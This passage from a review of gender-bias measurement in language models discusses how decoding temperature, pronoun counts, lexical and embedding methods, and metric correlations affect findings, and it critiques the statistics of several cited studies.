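Some of the toxic texts did not insult the group in the prompt. One, for example, described a bride as a rape victim. Akyürek and colleagues recommend reporting results for several prompt sets, tools and decoding settings side by side, with human ratings for a sample of the texts.

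### Tests on newer models

Temperature has had smaller and less consistent effects in recent tests, though most of these did not count pronouns. *FAIRGAMER* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 making decisions for video game characters, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the model's fairness score by at most about 5 percent. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), the same increase lowered the rate of biased code from Llama-3.1-8B from about 0.51 to 0.43 but hardly affected Qwen3-8B. *DIF* (2025) found that temperature added a lot of noise to its implicit bias scores, with no clear pattern across models.

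The effect of temperature can also depend on the bias score. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Nepali culture, reports that average agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as temperature increased. A second score, for bias in sentences the models completed, did not change linearly with temperature.

*SPAGBias* (2026), which asked models to associate places with men or women, found that temperature had little effect in most models. But when a model gave "man" and "woman" nearly equal probabilities, a temperature close to zero widened the gap between them. If the probabilities were 51 and 49 percent, greedy decoding would choose the more likely word every time, so a word count could show complete bias in a model with almost no preference.

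*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* used OLMo 3 to generate stories at temperatures from 0.2 to 1. Each increase of one standard deviation in temperature multiplied the odds of a female character by 0.71. Over the whole range, that amounts to a factor of about 0.4, which would lower a female share of 80 percent to about 61 percent. The analysis estimated a single temperature effect for all 15 occupations, so it would not show whether higher temperatures moved the female shares of nurses and carpenters towards 50 percent from opposite sides.

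Diffusion language models have another decoding setting that can affect who appears in the text. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA, one such model, proposes a word for every blank and by default keeps the proposals with the highest probabilities. If "he" has a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.4, a proposed "she" is less likely to be kept, and the program may draw a different word for that blank later. Che and colleagues estimate that this default multiplies the odds of the more likely word by about 2.3, which would reduce a 40 percent chance of "she" to 22 percent.

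For stories about a manager, LLaDA put 66 percent of its probability on a woman, but its default method wrote a woman in only 21 percent of them. Favouring the likelier option can't explain this, since that option was a woman. Che and colleagues also found that filling the most confident positions first tends to create a male-leaning context before the first pronoun. They tested this by taking partly written stories about occupations for which LLaDA had little preference between men and women, and completing them all in random order. The main character was male in 69 percent of the stories whose first positions were filled in order of confidence, and in 49 percent of those whose first positions were filled in random order.

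Both story studies used language models to label gender, partly because of the limits of word lists. In the OLMo 3 experiment, 15.9 percent of the stories with a stated gender were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. The labelling model matched the stated gender in 90.5 percent of cases. Che and colleagues checked their labels against a pronoun-counting rule. Where the two disagreed, human annotators agreed with the model 72 percent of the time and with the rule 23 percent of the time.

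## Who appears and how they are described in text from recent chat models

A pronoun count can show that a model writes about as many women as men, but not whether it describes them alike. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) distinguish who is represented from how they are represented. The three chat models they tested wrote about more women than US labour figures suggest, but gave women and men different hobbies, virtues and life stories.

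### More women than in the workforce

Mickel and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to write personas and short biographies of people in 63 occupations, using prompts that did not mention gender. Each model wrote 100 texts for each combination of prompt and occupation.

They labelled the texts by counting gendered words, much as BOLD's word-list rule does. A text counts as female if words such as "she", "her", "female" and "Mrs." outnumber their male equivalents. It counts as non-binary if it contains a term such as "nonbinary" and "they" and "their" outnumber all the gendered words. The rule was over 99.6 percent accurate on texts whose prompts had stated a gender. For texts from the neutral prompts, it could label only 80 percent of those from GPT-3.5, compared with 94 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 98 percent for Llama. If 60 percent of the labelled GPT-3.5 texts were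 female, the female share of all its texts from neutral prompts could be from 48 to 68 percent.

In most occupations, women appeared in more of the texts than men did, and their share of the texts exceeded their share of the US workforce. This overrepresentation was greater in the two newer models, but it did not extend to manual jobs such as plumber and carpenter. The rule labelled no texts from GPT-3.5 or Llama as non-binary.

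Mickel and colleagues report a standard error below 0.003 for each share, which would make the percentages accurate to the nearest point. With 200 texts per occupation, the standard error can reach 0.035, a margin of about 7 points either way. The published values match the standard deviation divided by 200 instead of by the square root of 200. The overall pattern is strong enough to hold despite this discrepancy, but differences between individual occupations are less certain than reported.

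In a larger audit, *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) measured gender shares for individual jobs in over 1.5 million personas from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. The models filled in a gender field, so the researchers did not have to infer gender from pronouns. Women are 23 percent of US chefs but made up 59 to 100 percent of the chefs in the personas, depending on the model. In Gemini's personas, women were 85 percent of software developers and 78 percent of engineers, compared with 20 and 15 percent in the workforce.

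The models rarely mixed genders within a job. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every persona the same gender. A model can therefore produce many women overall by making some jobs entirely female and leaving others, such as truck driver, to men. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found a similar imbalance in stories about 106 occupations. Women made up over 80 percent of the characters in 35 occupations, while men exceeded that share in only five.

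Not every study finds a surplus of women. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models shifted towards men when generating media in local languages, mostly in India and Nigeria. It attributes the difference from earlier studies of stories to the roles, nationalities and languages in the prompts, and to whether researchers infer gender from pronouns or from names.

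### Finding the words that differ

To compare descriptions, Mickel and colleagues generated more texts until they had at least 100 about each gender for every prompt and occupation. They excluded occupations in which either gender made up less than 10 percent of the texts. This left fewer than 36 of the 63 occupations per model and removed the most segregated ones, such as nurses, who were all of one gender in the models' texts.

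They then searched for words that were significantly more common in one group's texts. This is a lexical count without a fixed list of target words:

z = (log odds of w in women's texts − log odds of w in men's texts) / standard error

A word passes if z is at least 1.96. The method first adds a number to both counts, based on how common the word is in general English and in the generated texts. This keeps rare words from passing because of a few chance appearances. Suppose the number is 5 and the two sets of texts are equally long. A word that appears 30 times in the women's texts and 10 times in the men's has a z of about

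log(35/15) / √(1/35 + 1/15) = 2.7

and passes. A word that appears three times in the women's texts and never in the men's has a z of only 0.8. For GPT-4o-mini's engineers, the words that passed included "empowered" and "young" for women and "startup" and "technical" for men.

A model can use female and male pronouns equally often and still describe women and men differently. Suppose it writes about 100 female and 100 male engineers, and the word "advocate" appears in 40 of the texts about women and 10 of the texts about men. The log ratio of female to male texts is zero for "engineer", but for "advocate" it is the natural log of 40/10, or 1.39. A word count can detect this difference if it covers more than job titles.

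Mickel and colleagues used an embedding measure to check whether these differences resembled the ones that appear when a prompt asks for "a woman" or "a man". They found the distinctive words in texts with a stated gender as well. For a list S of distinctive words from the texts without one:

score(S) = D(S, stated women) − D(S, stated men)

D is the average cosine distance, between word2vec vectors, from each word in S to its closest match in the other list. A negative score means S is closer to the words for stated women. In every occupation and model that could be compared, the women's list scored lower than the men's.

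Explicitly gendered words may account for part of this result. Mickel and colleagues removed pronouns before calculating the score, but the published word lists for software engineers still contain "female", "male", "girls" and first names such as Ava and Lucas. Such words would make the matching lists more similar even if the texts were otherwise the same.

The topics of the words are better evidence. The researchers grouped the words by meaning and kept 30 clusters that were at least 50 percent more prevalent for one gender and appeared in at least three occupations for every model. Most of these clusters were more prevalent for women, including ones about empathy, yoga, passion, inspiration, awards, diversity and advocacy. A cluster containing "sports" and "basketball" was more prevalent for men.

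### Three methods on the same completions

In *Job Unfair*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025) applied human annotation, embeddings and a lexical analysis to text in English and Italian. Their prompts state a gender, as in "they are a kitchen helper and they are", and the model completes the sentence. They tested nine open models: four base models and five tuned to follow instructions.

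Two annotators labelled 4,500 completions on four dimensions:

- whether the text kept the gender in the prompt
- whether it treated the subject as a person
- what it was about
- whether its language was agentic (about ambition or competence) or communal (about warmth or care for others)

In English, the topics differed only slightly by gender. The completions discussed personal identity in 23 percent of cases after "she" and 21 percent after "he", and physical appearance in 4 percent and 1 percent, respectively. The annotators found a clearer difference in tone, with communal language dominant for women in almost all the models.

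For the embedding analysis, Casula and colleagues removed the prompts and encoded only the completions. They repeatedly drew equal numbers of texts about women and men from 41 groups of occupations, sorted them into 41 clusters, and compared the results with randomly shuffled clusters. Texts about the same occupation tended to cluster together, with an effect size of about 0.55 when the gender was also the same and 0.50 when it differed. They conclude that gender largely shapes how models describe professions, but the gap between 0.55 and 0.50 is too small to support that. The results for different occupations are better evidence, because those texts clustered together less often than chance when the genders also differed but at about the chance rate when they matched.

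The lexical analysis measures a word's relevance to each gender using pointwise mutual information (PMI), weighted by word frequency and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A word's score for a gender is its relevance to that gender minus its relevance to each of the other two. For example, a word with a relevance of 0.6 after "she", 0.2 after "he" and 0.1 after "they" would score 0.3 for women. In the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, the top words for women were "mother", "woman", "child", "single" and "women". In the tuned version, they were "woman", "dedication", "pioneer", "craftswoman" and "dominate".

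All three methods showed gender differences, and in English their results broadly agree that tuning changed the text. Family roles such as "mother" dropped out of the ten most distinctive words for women in four of the tuned models. The embeddings of the tuned models' texts clustered more by occupation and less by gender. But the annotators' results were mixed, because agentic language about women increased and communal language also increased in most cases. A word list without "mother" can suggest more progress than readers would find in the full sentences.

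The methods disagreed more in Italian. The tuned Llama 70B's most distinctive words for women included "scienziata" (female scientist) and "professoressa" (female professor), which suggests high-status portrayals, but the annotators found less agentic language about women in the tuned models than in the base models. Casula and colleagues also infer from the word lists that most tuned models recognise gender-neutral Italian more reliably. In their annotations, however, the tuned models changed the gender of neutral subjects in 35 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for the base models.

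### What Italian grammar does to a count

The annotators' results show how much more often the models lost track of the subject in Italian:

| Problem | Masculine prompts | Feminine prompts | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: gender changed | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Italian: gender changed | 0% | 9% | 25% |
| English: subject not treated as a person | 1.0% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| Italian: subject not treated as a person | 8.0% | 27.9% | 26.6% |

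The last two rows combine three kinds of error: writing about an object, an abstract entity or the profession as a whole. When the models changed the gender in Italian, they made it masculine 90 percent of the time. Casula and colleagues give an overall Italian rate of 36.6 percent, which conflicts with their table. With equal numbers of masculine, feminine and neutral prompts, the overall rate would be about 11 percent.

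Some of the confusion comes from word endings. Italian uses "-trice" for women in some jobs, such as "scrittrice" (writer), and for machines, such as "lavatrice" (washing machine). "Macchina" (machine) was among the distinctive words after feminine prompts in several models.

An English pronoun rule would fail on this text because Italian speakers usually leave out "he" and "she", and they mark gender on articles, nouns and adjectives. "La farmacista è considerata" marks the pharmacist as a woman twice without using a pronoun. Possessives would also cause errors, because they agree with the thing owned. "Il suo lavoro" can mean either "his work" or "her work". Counting every feminine ending would produce errors too, since "persona" is grammatically feminine even when the person is a man.

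Grammar also affects broader word counts. In the base Llama 70B, the distinctive words for women included "soggette" and "prime", and those for men included "soggetto" and "primi". These are forms of the same two adjectives, "subject" and "first". A count that treats them as separate words shows a difference between women and men even if the sentences give the same information about both. Reducing each word to its dictionary form would remove this error, but it would also erase clues to the person's gender. A researcher would therefore have to record the gender first.

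Some of the embeddings' clustering by gender may come from gendered pronouns or endings, which remain in the completion after the prompt is removed.

### Gendered meaning without gendered words

Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, tested whether gender associations remain in text without pronouns or other gender labels. They collected 316 physical descriptions, such as "a chiseled jawline" and "an hourglass figure", from language models, novels, and people describing photographs and generated images. Then 304 US participants rated how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each attribute. Each participant rated a given attribute for only one gender, so they could not compare the genders directly.

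Of these descriptions, 53 percent (about 167) were significantly more strongly associated with one gender than with the others. If there were no real associations, about 16 would reach significance at the 5 percent level. A word list like BOLD's would label nearly all such descriptions neutral.

The ratings show which associations people share, but not how readers interpret a whole passage, because Wan and colleagues presented each description in isolation and named the gender in the question. Some descriptions refer to body shapes that differ on average between women and men, so their ratings are a weaker guide to the gender associations of words such as "empathetic" or "technical".

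The researchers also gave the rating task to 16 language models. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings correlated most strongly with the human averages (0.669), and GPT-OSS-20B's correlated least (0.173). Instruction-tuned models generally had smaller errors than their base versions, but their ratings did not consistently correlate better with people's. Tuning therefore does not seem to have removed the associations.

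Models also use such associations to guess a person's gender. *Guilt by Association* (2026) placed a concept linked to women or men before a question about someone's likely gender. Even when the person was not actively involved with the concept, concepts linked to women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2 to 34.8 percent.

### Why training might change pronouns more than descriptions

A plausible explanation is that training against overt stereotypes mainly changes the words that researchers count. Developers often tune chat models by rewarding preferred answers. A person or program judging one answer can easily notice that an engineer is "he" and favour a version with "she". A biography of a female engineer who mentors girls is unobjectionable by itself, and a tendency to describe female engineers this way becomes visible only across hundreds of biographies. Training based on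 judging answers one at a time would then be unlikely to change that tendency.

This is an inference, because none of these studies compared both the pronouns and the descriptions from a model trained with and without a penalty on stereotypes. Mickel and colleagues suspect that developers intervened to increase the number of women, but note that OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4o-mini.

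The OLMo 3 results in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* fit part of this explanation. Later training produced more women but kept the occupational stereotypes. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable results. The odds still varied widely by job. Compared with the odds for an artist, they ranged from 0.006 times as high for a carpenter to 8.21 times as high for a secretary.

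The cause of the increase remains unclear. Copying the example answers would not explain such a large shift, because they contained only 7.7 percent more female words than male ones, and most of their mentions of the tested jobs leaned male. The last stage also used tasks with checkable results, which need not involve stereotypes.

Other work offers indirect support. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) compared embeddings of models' feedback on student writing and found smaller differences when the gender cue was explicit than when it was implicit. The paper attributes this to safeguards that respond to explicit cues. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites earlier findings that safety training suppresses overt stereotyping but does not remove the underlying associations.

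### Which differences count as bias

Some differences in how people are described may be accurate. Mickel and colleagues cite research that women and other underrepresented groups face pressure to mentor junior colleagues and do diversity work, so a biography of a female engineer that mentions such work could reflect her likely experience. Mickel and colleagues object to the repeated pattern, which presents this work as women's responsibility rather than everyone's.

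The study counts a difference as harmful if it is statistically significant, recurs across occupations and models, and matches a pattern that social scientists have linked to harm. The first two criteria are reproducible, but the third leaves much to judgement. For example, the study treats the link between women and words such as "awards" and "inspire" as harmful because it can suggest that individual effort is enough to overcome unfair systems. If the models had mentioned awards more often for men, critics could have called that harmful too. The study did not ask readers whether the biographies seemed stereotyped, nor did it compare the biographies with how often real women and men in these jobs win awards or mentor others.

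Casula and colleagues take their definitions of agency and communion from social psychology. Their annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.853 where 1 is perfect agreement. But the annotators could see each subject's gender in the prompts, which may have influenced how they read ambiguous sentences. A better test would have hidden the gender, at least in English.

The OLMo 3 experiment gives the strongest support for the view that many differences are harmless. When the prompt left gender open, the base model's stories about women and men did not differ significantly in sentiment, regard, vocabulary or variety of content. Later training changed the two sets of stories in similar ways. When the prompt stated a gender, the base model portrayed women slightly more favourably, by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with a gap of 2.15 between teachers and mechanics.

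These scores can miss the differences that Mickel and colleagues found. A story about a woman who practises yoga and one about a man who plays basketball can be equally positive and varied. The OLMo 3 results are good evidence against a large difference in how favourably the model portrays women and men, but it may still give them different roles.

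## Whether either measure predicts behaviour, and why studies report several

A bias score is useful as a warning only if it predicts how a system will treat people. Many researchers assumed that embedding scores do. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, cite a survey that found a third of papers on bias in language technology focused on word embeddings. They knew of no study confirming that less biased embeddings lead to fairer applications, so they tested whether this was true.

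### Changing the embeddings and testing the application

In each experiment, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues scored a set of word vectors with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), trained a system that used them, and measured the system's bias. They then made the vectors more or less stereotyped, repeated both measurements for each new version, and correlated the two sets of scores.

They changed the vectors in two ways. First, they removed sentences from the training text before computing the vectors. Removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" reduces the stereotype, and removing sentences like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. Second, they edited finished vectors with an algorithm called Attract-Repel, which pulls chosen pairs of words together and pushes others apart. Both methods change which words are neighbours. Gonen and Goldberg had shown that removing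 a single gender direction leaves neighbours mostly unchanged, so it might have lowered the WEAT score without affecting the application.

The vectors came from word2vec and fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from vectors for the letter sequences inside it. The two applications were coreference resolution, tested on WinoBias, and hate speech detection, in English tweets that targeted men, women or neither and in Spanish tweets about women or migrants. The researchers measured bias as a gap between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) or recall (the share of true cases it finds).

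WEAT and application bias were positively correlated in only a few settings. For coreference, the correlation was moderate for both precision and recall with word2vec, but not significant with fastText. For hate speech in English, there was no overall relationship. A lower WEAT score tended to go with a smaller recall gap when the researchers edited finished vectors, but with a larger gap when they removed sentences, and both correlations were moderate. In Spanish, gender bias showed no positive correlation in any setting.

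The choice of algorithm also mattered before any modification. The English hate speech detector was 10 points more precise on tweets targeting men than on those targeting women when it used fastText vectors, but 4 points less precise when it used word2vec vectors from the same kind of text.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to judge progress in debiasing, although they still consider it a good way to describe bias in human texts. They tested static vectors in classification tasks, and none of their systems generated text.

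### The same test with matched words

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the WEAT and WinoBias scores reported by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured different stereotypes. The study used WEAT's standard lists, which compare careers with family, mathematics with the arts, and science with the arts, whereas WinoBias covers occupations such as doctor and secretary. Word vectors could link women to poetry without linking them to secretarial work.

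Katô and Miyao therefore took the words for WEAT from the test data. For coreference, they used the WinoBias occupations with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they used PMI to find words typical of hateful and harmless tweets and of tweets about each group, then chose suitable ones by hand. They generated 45 sets of vectors with different levels of bias and computed rank correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F1, which combines the two:

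| Task | Vectors | Standard WEAT lists | Words taken from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | word2vec | −0.16 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Coreference | fastText | −0.22 to −0.08 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | word2vec | −0.15 to −0.03 | −0.11 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, gender | fastText | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.21 |

Matching the words raised the correlation from almost none to strong for coreference, but changed it little for hate speech. A second embedding measure, based on a classifier, correlated with the coreference gaps at 0.56 to 0.67 with matched words. With the standard lists, Katô and Miyao did not reproduce the moderate word2vec correlation from the earlier study, so the correlation may depend on how the researchers generated the biased vectors.

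However, the matched runs also differed in which word vectors Katô and Miyao modified. In those runs they modified the vectors for an expanded list of WinoBias words, whereas in the other runs they modified those for words about careers, family, science and the arts. Attract-Repel therefore moved the same occupation words that WEAT then scored and the coreference system used. The correlation of about 0.9 is good evidence that deliberately changing those words' vectors affects the application, but weaker evidence that WEAT could rank ordinary embeddings, which differ from each other in many other ways.

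Even when the WEAT score was zero, the coreference system was not fair, with an F1 gap of about 0.1 (10 points out of 100) between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. One likely reason is that the system was also trained on OntoNotes, a set of annotated texts that can contain its own gender patterns. For this reason, Katô and Miyao warn against replacing the WinoBias test with WEAT.

They suggest that word associations are too far removed from the task of detecting hate speech. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, whereas coreference resolution on WinoBias essentially means linking a pronoun to an occupation.

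The gaps are also hard to interpret. If the vectors link men to hateful words, the detector should flag more tweets about men. It would then catch more of the real hate speech against men, which raises recall, but also flag more harmless tweets, which lowers precision, so F1 might hardly change. Katô and Miyao write that their results don't match these expectations well, because the correlations are small. But with matched words, all eight WEAT correlations for precision and recall (four for gender and four for race) have the expected sign, so a weak relationship seems more likely than none. Only one of them, 0.33 for gender and recall with word2vec, is clearly distinguishable from zero.

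### The same models with different test sentences

Changing the test data can also make a correlation disappear, even when the models stay the same. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) studied models trained to predict occupations from biographies. Some were trained on the original biographies, others on biographies balanced by gender or stripped of words such as "he" and "she". The internal measure was how easily a classifier could extract gender from a model's vectors. The behavioural measure was whether predictions were equally trustworthy for women and men.

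Orgad and Belinkov found that the internal measure accounted for 57 percent of the variation in the behavioural one when computed on the biographies (r² = 0.567), but only 2.5 percent when computed on WinoBias sentences (r² = 0.025). For the internal measure to predict behaviour, the sentences had to resemble those in the task and not just share its topic, since WinoBias is also about gender and occupations.

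The make-up of the test set can reverse the sign of a behavioural score. Orgad and Belinkov calculated the precision gap for each profession and correlated it with the share of women in that profession's training data. On the original test set, the correlation was 0.71. With the same model, it was −0.89 after they removed biographies from the test set until each profession had equal numbers of women and men.

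For example, suppose a test set has 90 female nurses, 10 male nurses, and 100 women and 100 men in other jobs. A model recognises 80 percent of the nurses of each gender, but mistakes 10 percent of the other women and 5 percent of the other men for nurses. Precision is 72 / (72 + 10), or 88 percent, for women and 8 / (8 + 5), or 62 percent, for men. If the test set keeps only 10 of the female nurses, precision drops to 8 / (8 + 10), or 44 percent, for women and stays at 62 percent for men. The recall gap is zero in both cases. Orgad and Belinkov's recall results were similarly stable, with a correlation of 0.78 before balancing and 0.75 after.

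These experiments suggest that mismatched materials explain most of the disagreement for coreference, where matching them raised the correlation from about zero to about 0.9. That result probably overstates what matching can achieve, since the researchers had moved the relevant words directly. Mismatch seems to explain little of the disagreement for hate speech, where the embedding score and the detector seem to measure different things. The biography models fall in between, because changing the sentences removed nearly all the agreement, but 43 percent of the variation remained unexplained even with matching sentences.

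### Short answers compared with stories, personas and exercises

None of these experiments tested word counts. The closest test is in *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025), which compared the probabilities of gendered words in a short answer with the gender of people in longer texts.

For the short test, the researchers gave a model a fragment such as "nurse is" and added up the probabilities of eleven male words coming next, then did the same for eleven female words. They rescaled the two sums to add up to 1, and did this for each of the 40 WinoBias occupations. The longer texts were bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, user personas of the kind that product designers write, and short exercises for people learning English. Most models wrote 30 texts for each task and occupation. The researchers labelled each text by its pronouns and left out texts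 without any.

They computed three scores from the male and female shares for each occupation. Neutrality is the average absolute difference between the shares. Skew is the average male share minus the average female share. Stereotype is the average share that matches the occupation's majority gender minus the average share that goes against it. With 20 female-majority and 20 male-majority occupations, four extreme cases would score as follows:

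| Who appears in the texts | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of women and men in every job | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only women in every job | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Only the majority gender in each job | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the minority gender in each job | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Lum and colleagues then ranked seven models, three versions of Llama-2 and four of Flan-PaLM, on the short test and on each longer task. The rank correlations were:

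| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Results on one longer task hardly predicted results on another either. Across nine models, now including GPT-4 and Mixtral, the average correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. These results suggest that a developer who tested a model on bedtime stories would learn very little about how its personas compare with those of other models.

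Seven models are too few to rule out a useful relationship, though. A rank correlation between seven pairs of scores has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so a true correlation of 0.5 could easily go undetected. Ranking also discards the size of the differences. If all seven models were about equally stereotyped, their order would be mostly noise, even if the short test had detected the stereotype in every one.

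Two further checks strengthen the negative result. For the Llama-2 models, Lum and colleagues looked for agreement across occupations instead of across models, and found none either. They also varied the wording, using ten short prompts and ten prompts for each longer task, and the correlations stayed low. Wording affected the short test's results more than those of any longer task. This may be because few natural continuations of "nurse is" begin with a gendered word, so the rescaled shares may depend on a small part of the model's probability.

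Their test of choosing the "least biased" model is less persuasive. On neutrality, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 was the least biased of the three sizes in the short test. It was also the least biased on three of the nine scores from longer tasks, as many as chance would give. For skew and stereotype, the researchers counted the lowest value as the least biased, even when it was negative. By that rule, a model that made every nurse a man and every carpenter a woman would rank as less biased than a balanced one.

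### Status associations and decisions

A newer experiment, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), asked recent models both what they associate with a surname and what they would decide about a person who has it. The surnames were Chilean and signal social class. The study didn't involve gender, embeddings or word counts, so it is relevant to them only by analogy.

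The study collected 8,256 responses from eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. To measure association, it gave each model only a person's surname and had it divide 100 points among possible universities or types of school for that person. To measure decisions, it had the models score invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each of the 192 profiles appeared with an elite surname, with a common one and without a name.

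The models associated elite surnames strongly with high-status outcomes, giving them 6 to 62 more points than common surnames. The difference was significant in seven models. However, elite surnames had almost no effect on the models' decisions. Gemini had the largest association, at 62.1 points, but gave candidates with elite surnames 0.01 points less on average than otherwise identical candidates with common surnames. In five models, the effect on decisions was small enough to pass a test for practical equivalence, which requires good evidence that the true difference is within 0.1 standard deviations of zero. Results for the other three were imprecise or close to that limit.

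Across the eight models, association and decision effects correlated at 0.201 (p = 0.633). This correlation is weak evidence by itself because, with only eight models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. Also, if hardly any model favours elite names, the decision effects hardly vary, which leaves little for the associations to predict. The equivalence tests are better evidence, and they show that several models can have a strong association that does not affect a structured decision.

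The models may still use the surname in other tasks, such as writing a story about the person. Most of the prompts gave them a scoring rubric and four relevant pieces of evidence, which may have left little room for assumptions based on the name. Removing the rubric's weights had no significant effect after correction for multiple tests. But Abdullah X did not run its planned checks with repeated runs and English prompts, because spending had passed a preset limit.

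### What agreement between measures can establish

Measurement theory can help interpret such results. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a construct, such as fairness or teaching ability, from the procedure used to measure it. They then ask whether the procedure is reliable and valid.

Reliability means that similar inputs give similar scores. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that fast, so the rating was probably at fault. Van der Wal and colleagues, in their paper on psychometrics, list several ways to test the reliability of a bias score, such as retraining the model with another random seed or rewording the prompt. Studies they cite found low consistency between BERT models trained with different seeds, but this could mean either that the measure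 is noisy or that the models really learned different biases.

Some embedding measures do badly on a simpler test of consistency across similar sentences. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) put occupations into nine sentence templates that were meant to add no meaning, such as "This is the" followed by the occupation. They scored 20 random selections of occupations with each template, using BERT's vector for the whole sentence. Interchangeable templates would have ranked the selections similarly, but many of the correlations between templates were weak, and some were negative. "There is the nurse" and "The nurse is there" use the same words, yet scores from those two templates had a slightly negative correlation. Results were more stable with the vector of the occupation word than with the vector of the whole sentence.

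Unreliable scores can't agree closely with anything else. If random errors are independent, the highest correlation to expect between two scores is

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the limit is 0.63, even if both measure exactly the same thing. A low correlation between a word count and an embedding measure is therefore hard to interpret until someone has checked how well each agrees with itself.

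Validity means that a score reflects the intended construct. It includes convergent validity, which means that measures of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity, which means that a measure does not track things it should be independent of. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which proposes a bias measure for search rankings, treats discriminant validity as a question of what else the measure captures. Embedding measures, for example, also capture word frequency. For tests that use prompts, van der Wal and colleagues point to general ability, because a small model that doesn't understand the question may answer at random and appear unbiased.

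Measures that share a method can also agree because of the method, even if they don't detect the same bias. Suppose researchers score several models for gender stereotypes and for religious ones, using a word count and an embedding measure for each. The two gender scores should correlate more strongly than the two embedding scores. If the embedding scores correlate more strongly, they probably reflect something about the vectors and not a particular stereotype. In Kattamuri and colleagues' Gemma experiment, the classifier score could agree with the embedding measure for this reason, since both use the same MiniLM vectors.

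Jacobs and Wallach give the higher-stakes example of COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS treats arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other programs that do the same, but they would all share the errors in arrest data. Agreement between measures is reassuring only if at least one of them has already passed other tests.

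Disagreement between measures can be informative too. If a word count falls while an embedding measure stays the same, the pronouns may have changed but not the topics. A researcher who reported only one measure would miss this. That is the main argument for reporting several, and it is strongest when the measures differ in method and the researcher says beforehand what each should detect.

### Objections to using several measures

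A researcher who computes many scores can publish only the flattering ones. If a debiasing method has no effect, the chance that at least one of ten independent tests is significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Reporting a single score doesn't prevent this, because readers can't tell how many others the researcher tried. Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers, mostly on reducing bias, and found that those that used behavioural measures typically had three or fewer and didn't explain the choice.

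A better safeguard is to choose the main score in advance, report all the others, and correct for the number of tests. Abdullah X did this, and it changed the conclusions. Llama 4 Maverick seemed to favour elite surnames in university admissions (p = 0.0099), but the p-value rose to 0.316 after correction.

Averaging several scores can also hide a conflict between them. When Orgad and Belinkov removed biographies to balance the test set, one fairness score rose from 1.94 to 9.15 while another fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Their average would rise from 1.04 to 4.58, which would look like a clear increase in bias, because the first score is on a much larger scale. An average would also hide the conflict in Gupta and colleagues' small GPT-2 model, which produced nearly balanced text but had stronger stereotypes in its embeddings. Scores for different things should stay separate, but averaging is reasonable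 for repeated versions of one measure, such as ten wordings of the same prompt.

Averaging several weak measures can reduce noise if their errors are independent. If three comparable scores correlate at 0.4 with each other, their average has a reliability of (3 × 0.4) / (1 + 2 × 0.4), or 0.67. But if they correlate because they share a flawed word list or a bad definition of bias, the average will repeat that flaw more consistently.

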